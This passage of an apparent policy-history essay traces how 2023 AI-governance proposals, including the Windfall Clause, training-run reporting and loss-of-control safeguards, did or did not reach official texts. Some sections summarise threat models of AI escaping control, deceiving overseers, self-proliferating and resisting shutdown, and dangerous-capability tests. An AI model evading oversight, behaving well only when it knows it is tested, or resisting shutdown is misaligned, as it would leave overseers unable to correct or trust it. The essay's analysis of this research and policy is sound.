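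The second was aid. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Britain announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners to pay for AI projects in developing countries, starting in Africa. The summit therefore offered poor countries money as well as words, but the amount was very small. The payment in the 2020 report's main example, $488 billion a year, is about 5,000 times as large.

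The American order also had an international part, but it provided for guidance instead of money. Biden asked the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) for a playbook on using AI in development and a research agenda covering AI's effects on jobs in other countries.

The third proposal, from Seger and colleagues, was to use licensed data sets to pay the writers and artists whose work trains AI models. The European negotiators agreed that developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. A novelist could use the summary to find out that a company had probably used her books and then ask for payment, but the agreement did not require the company to pay.

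### Losing control of AI

Official concern about very powerful AI began before the summit. In the March white paper, ministers planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which they classed as unlikely but severe. The duty fell on the government itself and was limited to monitoring.

In the more practical July commitments, the companies agreed to test their new models for several dangers, including the ability to copy themselves. In October the G7 added the risks that models could train other models and that an event could set off a chain reaction harming a whole city. Biden's order covered models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until official guidance on testing was ready, it also required companies to report any tests they had run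 for self-replication.

The fear of losing control of AI became law only in part, within a safety rule about the next generation of models. The order also told the Energy Department to build AI testing facilities that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, a scope well short of superintelligence.

The final AI Act of 2024 repeats the G7's list of dangers almost item by item, along with a phrase about "control" from the Bletchley Declaration. Officials were copying from each other, as is normal, so repeated mentions of self-replicating AI are not evidence that several governments had each thought hard about it.

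The British discussion paper has the fullest treatment. It describes two ways to lose control. People might hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until they can no longer take those decisions back. Or AI systems might seek influence because somebody told them to or because training gave them unintended goals. The paper also warns of a "race to the bottom" in which competing companies neglect safety, a problem that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled at FHI ten years earlier. It notes that many experts think a loss of control very unlikely, and ends by calling for more research.

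Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, went further in public. The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) quotes his warning on 26 October about humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a "superintelligence". The Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) reports that he also endorsed the statement, signed by hundreds of experts that year, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

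In the same speech, Sunak said the risks were nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. The concrete measure he announced was the AI Safety Institute. He offered only an aspiration about who would gain, promising people and their children "all the opportunities for a better future that AI can bring", as quoted in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

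A week later the Bletchley signatories, including China, acknowledged possible "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the potential for catastrophic harm. One of the summit's roundtables was devoted to losing control of AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) also warn, as GovAI's researchers had warned the White House, that a developer cannot take back a published model. The chair called for an open discussion of this, but no rule followed.

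The UN panel's list of functions included monitoring risks, coordinating the response to emergencies and holding countries to agreed norms. The panel also did not rule out binding global rules in future. These functions are roughly those of the first two of Dafoe's four models for an international body, but the panel did not propose a body to carry them out.

These texts all treat superintelligence, when they mention it at all, as an accident to prevent. Much of the Oxford work was about what should happen if the accident did not occur, including how to share the surplus and protect digital minds. No government took up any of these ideas in 2023.

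One of the more modest proposals in Bostrom's paper on dangerous inventions was that suppliers in biology should verify their customers' identities. This did reach the American order, in a part that had little to do with superintelligence. Biden told the White House science office to write a screening framework for companies that make DNA to order, and told the agencies that fund life sciences research to require their grantees to buy from companies that followed it. Many biosecurity experts had wanted this for years, so its inclusion is weak evidence of Bostrom's influence.

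### How far did each proposal get?

The table uses the five steps: published (1), put to officials (2), named in an official text (3), given a concrete measure (4) and made binding (5). An instruction to a government's own staff to set up a programme counts as step 4 rather than step 5 because it binds nobody outside the government.

| Proposal | Furthest step in 2023 | What the official texts contained |
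|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large training runs (the comparison) | 5 | The proposal itself, as an American legal duty |
| Windfall Clause | 1 | Nothing |
| Redistributing AI profits by other means | 2 | Nothing |
| Payments to people who lose work to AI | 3 | Altered: an order to study unemployment insurance and other support |
| Payment for work used in training | 2 | Altered: an EU agreement on disclosure, without payment |
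| Frontier AI Collaborative | 1 | An aim only: Bletchley and UN language on helping poorer countries |
| Wider access to AI and computing power | 4 | Altered: computing for researchers at home and a small aid programme |
| Safeguards against losing control of AI | 5 | Altered: test results inside the reporting duty |
| International body to set and enforce safety standards | 3 | An aim only: a UN list of functions, with no institution |
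| Checks on people who order DNA | 4 | Altered: a screening framework, backed by conditions on research grants |
| Sharing power and wealth after superintelligence | 1 | Nothing |
| Protection of digital minds | 1 | Nothing |

In the distributive proposals that got past step 2, public bodies and charities supplied most of the resources, and any AI companies that contributed chose how much to give. Proposals to take a share of a company's profits stopped at step 2 or earlier.

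Some of the scores are debatable. A stricter reader could put payments to displaced workers at step 2, because Biden ordered a study but did not propose a payment. A more generous reader could give the Frontier AI Collaborative some credit for the UN panel's interest in shared computing power. Neither change would affect the score of the Windfall Clause, which did not reach an official text.

### What became of the American and UN measures?

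President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, through Order 14148, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. A second order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the first. The separate parts had different fates:

- The duty to report large training runs ended with the order.
- The Commerce Department published draft rules on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but lost the instruction behind them a year later.
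- The Council of Economic Advisers and the Labor Department both published work on AI and jobs in 2024, and no new payment for displaced workers came of it.
- The instructions on competition lapsed.
- The National AI Research Resource survived, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for building on it.
- The State Department and USAID published their playbook and research agenda in 2024, and USAID closed the next year.
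- Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the DNA screening framework in May 2025.
- The July 2023 company commitments had no legal force to lose, and each company decides for itself how far to keep them.

The UN advisory body's final report of September 2024 went further than its interim report and recommended a global AI fund to help countries that lack computing power and skills. Governments did not create the fund, but in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted the same month, they asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding. They moved faster on the advisory body's proposals for expertise and discussion, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

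Concern about control of AI continued after the 2023 measures. In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, named autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" as a potential future risk, as quoted by the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

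## Why did safety rules travel further than profit sharing?

Governments turned one safety proposal into a legal duty in 2023, the reporting of large training runs, and never named a scheme for sharing AI companies' profits. Political scientists who ask why one idea reaches government and another doesn't often start from a theory that the American scholar John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely apart from each other:

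- Problems: conditions that officials have come to see as needing action, often because of a dramatic event or a striking statistic.
- Proposals: ideas that specialists draft, criticise and revise, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics: the public mood, the pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

An idea has its best chance in a policy window, a short period when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable. Usually someone has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. One might be a researcher, a lobbyist or a senator who has spent years looking for a problem to attach a proposal to.

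The theory is loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for generating rival explanations to check against the record of 2023.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Redistribution was rare in American AI policy well before 2023. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 AI documents that the US federal government published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 28 mentioned inequality or inclusion, but only a "vanishingly small number" called for changes to the social safety net or for redistributive taxes. The documents discussed training skilled workers much more.

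Schiff offered three tentative reasons. Redistribution may have gone beyond what American policymakers would tolerate. Officials may have preferred problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy. And no agency was responsible for inequality across society, whereas the federal road safety agency could deal with the safety of driverless cars. Schiff alone coded the documents, so another reader might have counted differently. Still, the finding means nothing specific to 2023 can fully explain why profit sharing was absent that year.

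Other studies examine what changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch as a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to an issue, and argues that it gave the largest technology companies more power over policy. According to the National University of Singapore, their 2026 sequel calls these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they work in all of Kingdon's streams at once. A company can shape how officials see a problem, offer the solution and own the technology the solution requires.

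### A safety proposal that failed

A safety purpose was not enough to get an idea adopted. The United States did not start licensing frontier developers in 2023, although Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Microsoft soon proposed licences for "highly capable" models, and suggested identifying them by computing power until somebody found a better measure.

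Two senators from different parties, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, put licensing into a framework for legislation that September. The text from Blumenthal's office would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body, test their models before release and report accidents. The body could audit developers and would monitor AI's effects on employment, but the framework includes nothing about sharing profits.

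Licensing therefore had the support of the head of the best-known AI company and a bipartisan pair of senators, though Congress did not enact it. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, also favoured licensing.

The industry was split. According to Axios (2023), Google and IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. In a submission sent on the same day as GovAI's, IBM told the White House science office that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle". Stability AI, which released models for anyone to download, feared that only a few firms would be able to continue advanced research. Hawley himself worried about a system so onerous that only the largest companies could comply.

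Tom Wheeler, a former head of the agency that licenses the American airwaves, made the fullest case against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). In his experience, licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them. He also expected people to avoid AI licensing by running free models, as pirate radio stations broadcast without permission.

The failure of licensing is also evidence against the hypothesis that safety rules went ahead because they served the biggest companies, since licensing would probably have protected those companies more than any other proposed rule.

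### Did it matter which powers governments already had?

The American reporting duty and the licensing plan had similar aims and many of the same supporters, but only the licensing plan needed a new law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require legislation. The reporting duty could use section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

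Biden's 2023 order stretched that power by requiring companies to keep reporting indefinitely. The Commerce Department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that mattered to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Some Republicans and industry groups questioned whether the order's requirement was legal, but as of mid-2024 nobody had sued.

The Defense Production Act could not be stretched in the same way to cover profit sharing. It allows a president to pay companies, through subsidies, loans and promises to buy their products, but only Congress can tax them. The Act also protects companies from competition law when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved, which might have removed one obstacle to a joint Windfall Clause. But those agreements must serve national defence, and an agreement to give away profits would hardly do that.

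Distributive measures that didn't need a new law fared better than profit sharing, as expected if the need for a new law was what mattered. Biden ordered a study of help for displaced workers and a pilot that would lend computing power to researchers. Britain paid into an aid programme. The table compares the main cases.

| Proposal | Mainly about safety? | Organised backing in 2023? | Did it need a new law or a company's money? | Result in 2023 |
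|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting of large training runs | Yes | Yes | No | Binding order |
| US licensing of frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not enacted |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a bill was nearly finished | Agreed in December |
| Computing power for American researchers | No | Yes | No | Pilot ordered |
| Sharing AI companies' profits | No | Very little | Yes | Not named in any main text |

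Five cases are too few to prove much. Profit sharing lacked both organised backing and an easy legal route, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. Comparing reporting with licensing is more informative, because both had backing and only licensing needed a statute.

European legislators did agree new obligations in 2023, an apparent exception, but they had an existing bill to work with. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators could add rules for general-purpose models when it was already close to agreement. No European bill to tax AI profits was that far along. A tax would also have needed the consent of every member state, while the AI Act needed only a large majority of them.

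In February 2023 the US Commerce Department announced that any chipmaker receiving more than $150 million in direct subsidies would have to share part of its returns with the government if they were well above its forecasts. The payment was capped at 75% of the company's subsidy. The rule resembled a small windfall clause because companies agreed in advance to share unexpectedly high returns. Officials could insist on it because the companies wanted the subsidies, but they had no comparable leverage over the AI laboratories, which raised their money from investors. The rule also weakens Schiff's suggestion that American policymakers would not tolerate redistribution, at least where a company had taken public money.

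The legal explanation doesn't account for the companies' July commitments to the White House, which were voluntary and needed no law but still left out profit sharing.

### Did anyone press for profit sharing?

Profit sharing may have travelled less far because hardly anyone asked companies to do it. If so, the public submissions of 2023 should barely mention it, and distributive ideas with organised supporters should have done better.

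GovAI's researchers gave profit sharing one sentence in their reply to the White House, but described the reporting of training runs in detail. Unlike profit sharing, computing power for researchers had the support of universities and a federal task force, which delivered a full plan in January 2023.

Nobody had done that work for the Windfall Clause. In the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 announcement of the clause, O'Keefe and his co-authors described themselves as "thoroughly supportive of public solutions", but three years later there was still no draft bill for a minister or senator to introduce. The organisation now called the Windfall Trust came too late to affect the 2023 agenda. In late 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute was still moving the project into a separate body, and the plans for legal structures, investment rules and a payment formula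 were at the research stage.

Advocacy doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Licensing had powerful advocates and still failed. The Adam Smith Institute asked British ministers for trials of a basic income, but they did not take up the request.

People who lobby governments tend to ask for what they think they can get. O'Keefe and colleagues had already written in 2020 that a global tax on AI profits seemed politically infeasible. If other researchers thought the same, the legal and political obstacles partly caused their silence in 2023, and the two explanations overlap. Nobody involved is known to have explained the silence publicly, so this is a guess.

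### What would the companies have given up?

Companies were already doing much of what they promised in the July commitments. OpenAI had published a long account of its testing when it released GPT-4 in March, and Muehlhauser cited that document as an example of the kind of testing he wanted the government to require. Promising to keep testing added little burden for OpenAI, whereas profit sharing would have taken money from its investors.

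If cost to owners decided what companies would accept, we would expect their pledges to stay close to existing practice and the companies to resist anything that went much further. The July commitments fit the first prediction well. Even the most distributive of them, on training for students and workers, didn't specify an amount of money.

The second part fits less well, because OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing, which would have gone much further than testing. Unlike a donation, however, a licence can earn back what it costs a company by keeping out competitors.

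O'Keefe and colleagues would have objected that signing would cost little for a company with only a 1% chance of a windfall. That argument fit 2020 better than 2023, when investors were putting billions of dollars into OpenAI because they thought its chances were much higher. OpenAI's profit cap was the only comparable promise any laboratory was known to have made, and by then OpenAI was loosening it.

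This explanation is plausible but untested. No government is known to have asked an AI company for a share of its profits in 2023, so there is no refusal on record.

### Was the threshold too far away?

The clause would have required large payments only on windfall profits, defined as those above 1% of gross world product, or a little over $1 trillion in 2023. That was more than nine times the roughly $114 billion that Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned before tax that year. Apple would have just passed the clause's lower threshold and owed less than $100 million.

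However, Biden's order imposed a safety rule even though no known model had reached its threshold either. The important difference was probably the expected wait, which was a year or two for the order and about 40 years in the main example given for the profit-sharing clause.

A long wait also affects who will campaign for a measure. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that rules for future technologies are unpopular because companies bear the costs at once and the public sees the benefits much later, if at all. The Windfall Clause avoided the early costs, but it had no early benefits either. A translator who lost work to ChatGPT in 2023, for example, would have received nothing from it. Nobody therefore had a strong reason to campaign for it.

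The Windfall Clause would not have taken effect immediately, which explains its absence from the 2023 agenda better than it explains the absence of distributive ideas in general. Some of those ideas, such as paying writers whose books had trained the models, would have taken effect immediately, and governments did not require any AI company to fund them in 2023 either.

### Did the events of 2023 dramatise danger?

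The best-known AI events of 2023 were warnings. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May, hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk of extinction. If these warnings steered policy, we would expect governments to have changed direction after them.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that a sense of crisis, which policymakers understood as a threat to humanity, led the British government to change its approach to AI. The government's move from regulating uses of AI to testing the models themselves fits that account.

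Wealth and work may also have had dramatic events of their own. On 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. In March, Goldman Sachs economists had estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May, partly over AI, and the actors followed in July.

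One difference is that people who warned about AI's dangers also asked governments to act. Altman told senators that AI could go badly wrong and asked for an agency in the same hearing. When Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion, no prominent person brought a government a draft bill in response. In Kingdon's terms, officials could see a problem but had no proposal for addressing it, which again points to the shortage of advocates.

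Events therefore explain the timing of the safety rules fairly well, but they explain less about why redistribution was absent, since Schiff found it missing from American documents years before ChatGPT.

### Did funders steer the work?

Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, backed the centre as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and profit sharing was not among Muehlhauser's policy ideas. With these priorities, it might well have left work on distributing AI's gains short of money.

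Open Philanthropy put catastrophic risk first, but it had also helped pay for the Windfall Clause three years earlier. The acknowledgments in the Future of Humanity Institute's report on the clause name it as a funder, alongside the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy might also have paid for a campaign if someone had proposed one.

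Funders' wishes are also a poor guide to what governments did. Biden's order included some of what Muehlhauser wanted, such as reporting on large training runs and big computing clusters, but not the licences he wanted for either. It also launched a pilot of something very similar to a national research cloud, which Muehlhauser had deliberately left out of his proposals because he guessed that it would speed up AI and give more people the means to train dangerous models.

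Funders may have influenced what the researchers wrote about, but that explains little about what officials did with the work. Even the influence on researchers is an inference, because there is no public record of a researcher who wanted to work on profit sharing in 2023 and could not get a grant.

### Had others already taken up the question?

Officials who wanted advice on AI and incomes could get it outside Oxford. Unions, tax economists and the Partnership on AI, which the Oxford researchers behind the clause had hoped to work with, all had their own programmes. If officials relied on these groups instead, official measures on distribution should resemble the groups' ideas.

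The Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* came out in June 2023, after three months of checks with unions, companies and policymakers. The guidelines include a method for assessing how an AI product is likely to affect jobs, with lists of good and bad signs. About 13 pages of recommendations are for companies that build or use AI, and roughly one page is for policymakers.

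The project grew out of a different theory of how to share the gains. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), by Katya Klinova and Anton Korinek, proposes judging AI systems by how much they raise or lower demand for human work, so that companies and governments can steer development towards systems that help workers. Steering tries to keep wages from falling so that there is less need for redistribution, whereas the Windfall Clause would let companies build whatever they liked and have them share the profits afterwards.

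Unions also concentrated on the workplace. The NYC Central Labor Council's *AFL-CIO and Microsoft Announce New Tech-Labor Partnership on AI* describes a December 2023 agreement between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. Microsoft would share information about AI trends with labour leaders, listen to workers when developing the technology and support policies on skills. It also accepted a framework for staying neutral when its workers tried to organise. The published aims did not include a share of Microsoft's AI profits.

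Meanwhile, tax officials were working on how to tax the profits of large companies in general. In October 2023, the month of Biden's order, negotiators at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a draft treaty for the very largest multinationals. It would give the countries where a company's customers live the right to tax a quarter of its profit above a 10% margin. Countries would have shared some extreme profits, whether from AI or not, but the treaty has never taken effect.

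The good practices for employers that Biden ordered are close to what the unions and the Partnership on AI wanted. This shows that officials listened to groups that were already talking to them about work, but not that those groups kept profit sharing out.

The two camps overlapped. Klinova had commented on a draft of the 2020 report, and Korinek was GovAI's economist in 2023. They could easily have argued for both approaches, since a government can steer AI towards useful jobs and still tax the profits.

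### What changed by 2026?

By the summer of 2026, senators, AI companies and the president were all discussing a public share in the gains from AI. Several conditions had changed since 2023, and those changes help distinguish between the possible explanations for why safety rules had travelled further than profit sharing.

The companies' value was now hard to ignore. Bearer-Friend and Polcz begin *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* with the trillion-dollar stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. They argue that investors were counting on AI to replace a lot of paid work. Fear for jobs and anger about wealth had become parts of the same problem. This fits the view that events matter, and suggests that 2023 lacked an event connecting the companies' profits to job losses.

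A proposal was also ready, because two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, had published a plan for a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restock the beds of Chesapeake Bay. By their own account, Senator Sanders put their idea into practice with the bill he introduced on 18 June, though the bill's summary gives other precedents. It is still a good example of Kingdon's sequence, in which specialists work out a scheme and a politician takes it up when the public mood changes.

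The Windfall Trust had also become an advocate. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects. Its founder had worked between government and technology for two decades, and the small group behind the 2020 report mostly lacked that experience.

The main American proposals of 2026 also lend some support to the explanation about distant thresholds. They would take effect immediately or within months, and none would require a company to earn the equivalent of 1% of the world's output first.

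Cost to the owners now looks like a less decisive reason than it did. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company. It may have hoped to avoid a larger demand, since Sanders wanted 50%. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see any such voluntary deal as a trade in which the public never learns what the government has given up. Companies will apparently discuss sharing when they expect something in return or face a larger demand, and neither condition applied in 2023.

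The weakest explanation is that profit sharing got less attention because others had already taken it up. Unions, tax economists and the Partnership on AI were still active, but their presence did not keep profit sharing from later becoming a subject of debate. There is also no sign that this happened because AI safety funders changed their minds.

The proposed taxes had reached the agenda, but none has become law. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) warned in April that the executives' sweeping proposals might be unrealistic, because Congress had so often become stuck on privacy and social media. Yet in June 2026 the executive branch used its existing power over exports to force Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline for some weeks. This was again possible without a new statute, which a claim on profits would require.

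So much changed between 2023 and 2026, including the president and the power of the technology, that comparing the two years can't show how much each explanation contributed. It can only show that an explanation is consistent with both.

### How the explanations rank

The order below reflects how well each explanation fits both the successes and the failures of 2023, and whether it still fits in 2026.

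| Rank | Explanation | Support | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety rules could use existing powers, and redistribution could not | Strong | The record, including the contrast with licensing |
| 2 | Few people pressed for profit sharing | Strong for public requests | The record for the silence, inference for its effect |
| 3 | Events drew attention to danger | Moderate | Cheung's study for Britain, inference elsewhere |
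| 4 | Testing was cheap for companies, and sharing profits was not | Moderate | Mostly inference, since nobody is known to have asked |
| 5 | The clause applied only at very distant profits | Moderate for the clause, weak for other schemes | Inference from its terms |
| 6 | Funders put catastrophic risk first | Weak | The record for their priorities, inference for the effect |
| 7 | Other groups had taken up the question | Weak | Inference from a resemblance |
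| 8 | Safety rules served the largest companies | Weak | Inference, and the failure of licensing counts against it |

The first two explanations, the lack of a legal route and the shortage of advocates, apply at different stages. A government can raise an idea in a consultation paper without the legal power to carry it out, as British ministers did when they asked about a possible duty to report large models. The lack of a legal route therefore can't explain why profit sharing never appeared even as a question. The shortage of advocates explains that better. Even if GovAI had pressed hard for a windfall tax in 2023, though, the fate of licensing suggests that the proposal would have led to a hearing and perhaps a senator's framework, but not a law.

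The rankings in the middle of the table are the least certain. The fourth explanation would move close to the top if even one document showed that officials had raised profit sharing with the companies before the July commitments and that the companies had refused.

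## Why did the work on superintelligence reach policy only in part?

Unlike profit sharing, the fear of losing control of a superintelligent machine reached government in 2023. It did so because researchers had turned it into questions that a company could answer about the model it was building that year. Most of the other Oxford work on superintelligence was hard to turn into such questions.

### From a future machine to a present test

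The control problem, as Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence*, is about the goals a future machine might have, which nobody can inspect. It is easier to ask which abilities a machine would need to escape human control, and then look for those abilities in existing models.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published a list of such abilities in May. The 21 authors included Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, Dafoe, who was by then at Google DeepMind, and Leung, who was at OpenAI. They named nine dangerous capabilities:

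- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
- getting or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- building other AI systems
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is being tested
- self-proliferation, meaning that it could break out of its developer's computers, earn money and pay for its own computing

The list addresses two different fears. A criminal could misuse a model that is good at hacking, while situational awareness would mainly help an AI that was trying to evade its overseers. People worried about terrorists or superintelligence could therefore support the same tests.

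Shevlane and colleagues also offered a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it had harmful goals. An official who follows this rule doesn't have to predict whether machines will turn against people, which is the most disputed part of Bostrom's argument. The threshold for "extreme" harm was also much lower than at FHI. Tens of thousands of deaths would count, whereas Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis was about the deaths of more than a billion people.

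Some of the tests already existed. The Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, had checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

These tests are better at measuring what a model can do than what it is inclined to do. A model might say it does not mind being shut down and still resist when it has a real chance to. It might also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of a model's goals to be the hardest to build, so the method was weakest on the problem that had originally worried Bostrom.

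The last step was to make companies report the results. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers consider reporting them. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments set up registration and reporting requirements. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. It also suggested exempting models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which cost roughly $100 million.

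President Biden's order of October 2023 has the same threshold for general models as the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and its definition of a dangerous model includes three of the paper's four examples, leaving out disinformation. The paper describes evading control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order repeats the phrase with "or" in place of "and". Policies do not usually resemble papers nearly this closely. The drafters may have used the paper, or both groups may have drawn on a common source, such as discussions with the companies.

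The fear that humanity might lose control of its future became a modest reporting duty, which did not require companies to run any tests. Paul Scharre pointed out in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, that companies did not need approval before releasing a model. The order also left open what would happen if officials found a company's precautions inadequate.

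### What dropped out on the way

Each step made the problem easier for an official to handle, and each left something out.

| Step | The question | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Could people lose control of a superintelligent system? | Who should share in the surplus if they keep control |
| Dangerous capabilities | What could a model do to people? | What people might do to a digital mind |
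| Tests | Does this model have those abilities? | Harms that depend more on society than on the model |
| Duty to report | Has the developer told its government the results? | How countries should share power in the long term |

Bostrom and colleagues had put AI safety and the sharing of wealth under separate headings, and only AI safety entered the chain.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged one of the omissions. They left out "structural risks" such as rising inequality, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Dafoe, one of the authors, had helped to introduce the idea of structural risk a few years earlier, so the group had not simply overlooked it.

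In a 2020 essay, Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change. It is hard to name one person who could have prevented these by being more careful. In cases of accident or deliberate misuse, someone could usually have stepped in just before the harm. A regulator can write a rule for that person, such as a developer about to release a model. Nobody is in a similar position to step in over the distribution of wealth after superintelligence.

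The omission of digital minds has a simpler cause, which is that all nine capabilities concern danger to people. A regulator could learn that a model was skilled at deception without learning anything about whether it could suffer.

FHI's work on races survived as a warning about sharing test results. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams take more risks when they know a rival is close. Shevlane and colleagues worried that a laboratory might see a competitor's results, realise it was behind and cut corners to catch up. They suggested, as one option, that laboratories tell each other only when a model passed a high threshold. The American order largely avoided this problem because it required companies to send their results to the government rather than to each other.

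### OpenAI used the word

A few public figures addressed superintelligence by name in the policy debate of 2023. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May, six days after Altman testified to the Senate. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

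OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" made three suggestions. The leading developers should coordinate, either through a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and be able to restrict its release. There should also be more research on making superintelligence safe. The paper wanted companies below the threshold to be free of licences and audits, and described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies.

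This authority would resemble Dafoe's second model for an international body. The two may be connected, since the post thanks Jade Leung, who co-wrote the Windfall Clause, and Miles Brundage, a former FHI researcher.

The OpenAI post shows that some people were willing to discuss superintelligence in public, but it came from a company, and no government set up the authority it proposed. It also left out the same subjects as the official texts. Altman and his co-authors promised astonishing economic growth and wanted people around the world to decide democratically what limits AI should have. They did not say who should receive the wealth, even though OpenAI still had its profit cap.

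### How much access did Oxford already have?

Oxford's researchers had been talking to politicians for years. The main account of this is *AI*, the University of Oxford's case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. The framework grades British university research and helps decide its public funding, so the university had an incentive to describe its influence generously.

The university claimed to have influenced Parliament in three cases. It said Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI had informed a House of Commons committee's 2016 call for a standing commission on AI. A House of Lords committee heard from Bostrom in 2017, then recommended more funding for doctoral students and a rule that applicants for AI research grants show awareness of possible misuse. A cross-party group of parliamentarians quoted Dafoe before recommending that Britain pay more attention to AI policy abroad.

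These examples show that politicians listened to people from FHI. They are weaker evidence of influence, because a committee hears from many witnesses and can only advise ministers. The recommendations were also far from Bostrom's main concerns. The call for more doctoral students, for example, did not depend on a theory of superintelligence. The case study includes the Windfall Clause in its account of the research but attributes no effect on policy to it.

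The claim about funders has better support. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to work on risks from advanced AI, and a staff member confirmed by email that Bostrom's work had contributed to its decisions.

In the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, UK ministers also wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose goals conflict with people's. They made the Office for AI responsible for coordinating how government assessed long-term safety, and promised to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks.

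This was 14 months before ChatGPT's release, so British interest in the subject predated the alarm of 2023. Ministers did not say in that passage whose research had persuaded them, and Oxford was not the only possible source. They also promised only to study the problem, which required nothing of any company.

### Dafoe's account of how research has an effect

Dafoe thought AI governance research was useful mainly for preparing experts, and less for producing proposals that governments would adopt. In the 2020 essay he called the expectation that research works through such proposals the "product model", and thought it suited problems with a clear answer, such as finding a vaccine. He estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came instead from training experts, giving them credibility and connecting them with each other. Those experts can help later, when a chief executive,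 general or head of state has to make an important decision.

Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI, drafted many years ahead, was "almost guaranteed to fail". He compared AI to nuclear weapons, which H. G. Wells imagined in 1913. Wells helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race, but the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. Dafoe concluded that experts should be ready to adapt what they know and should have the trust of the people in power.

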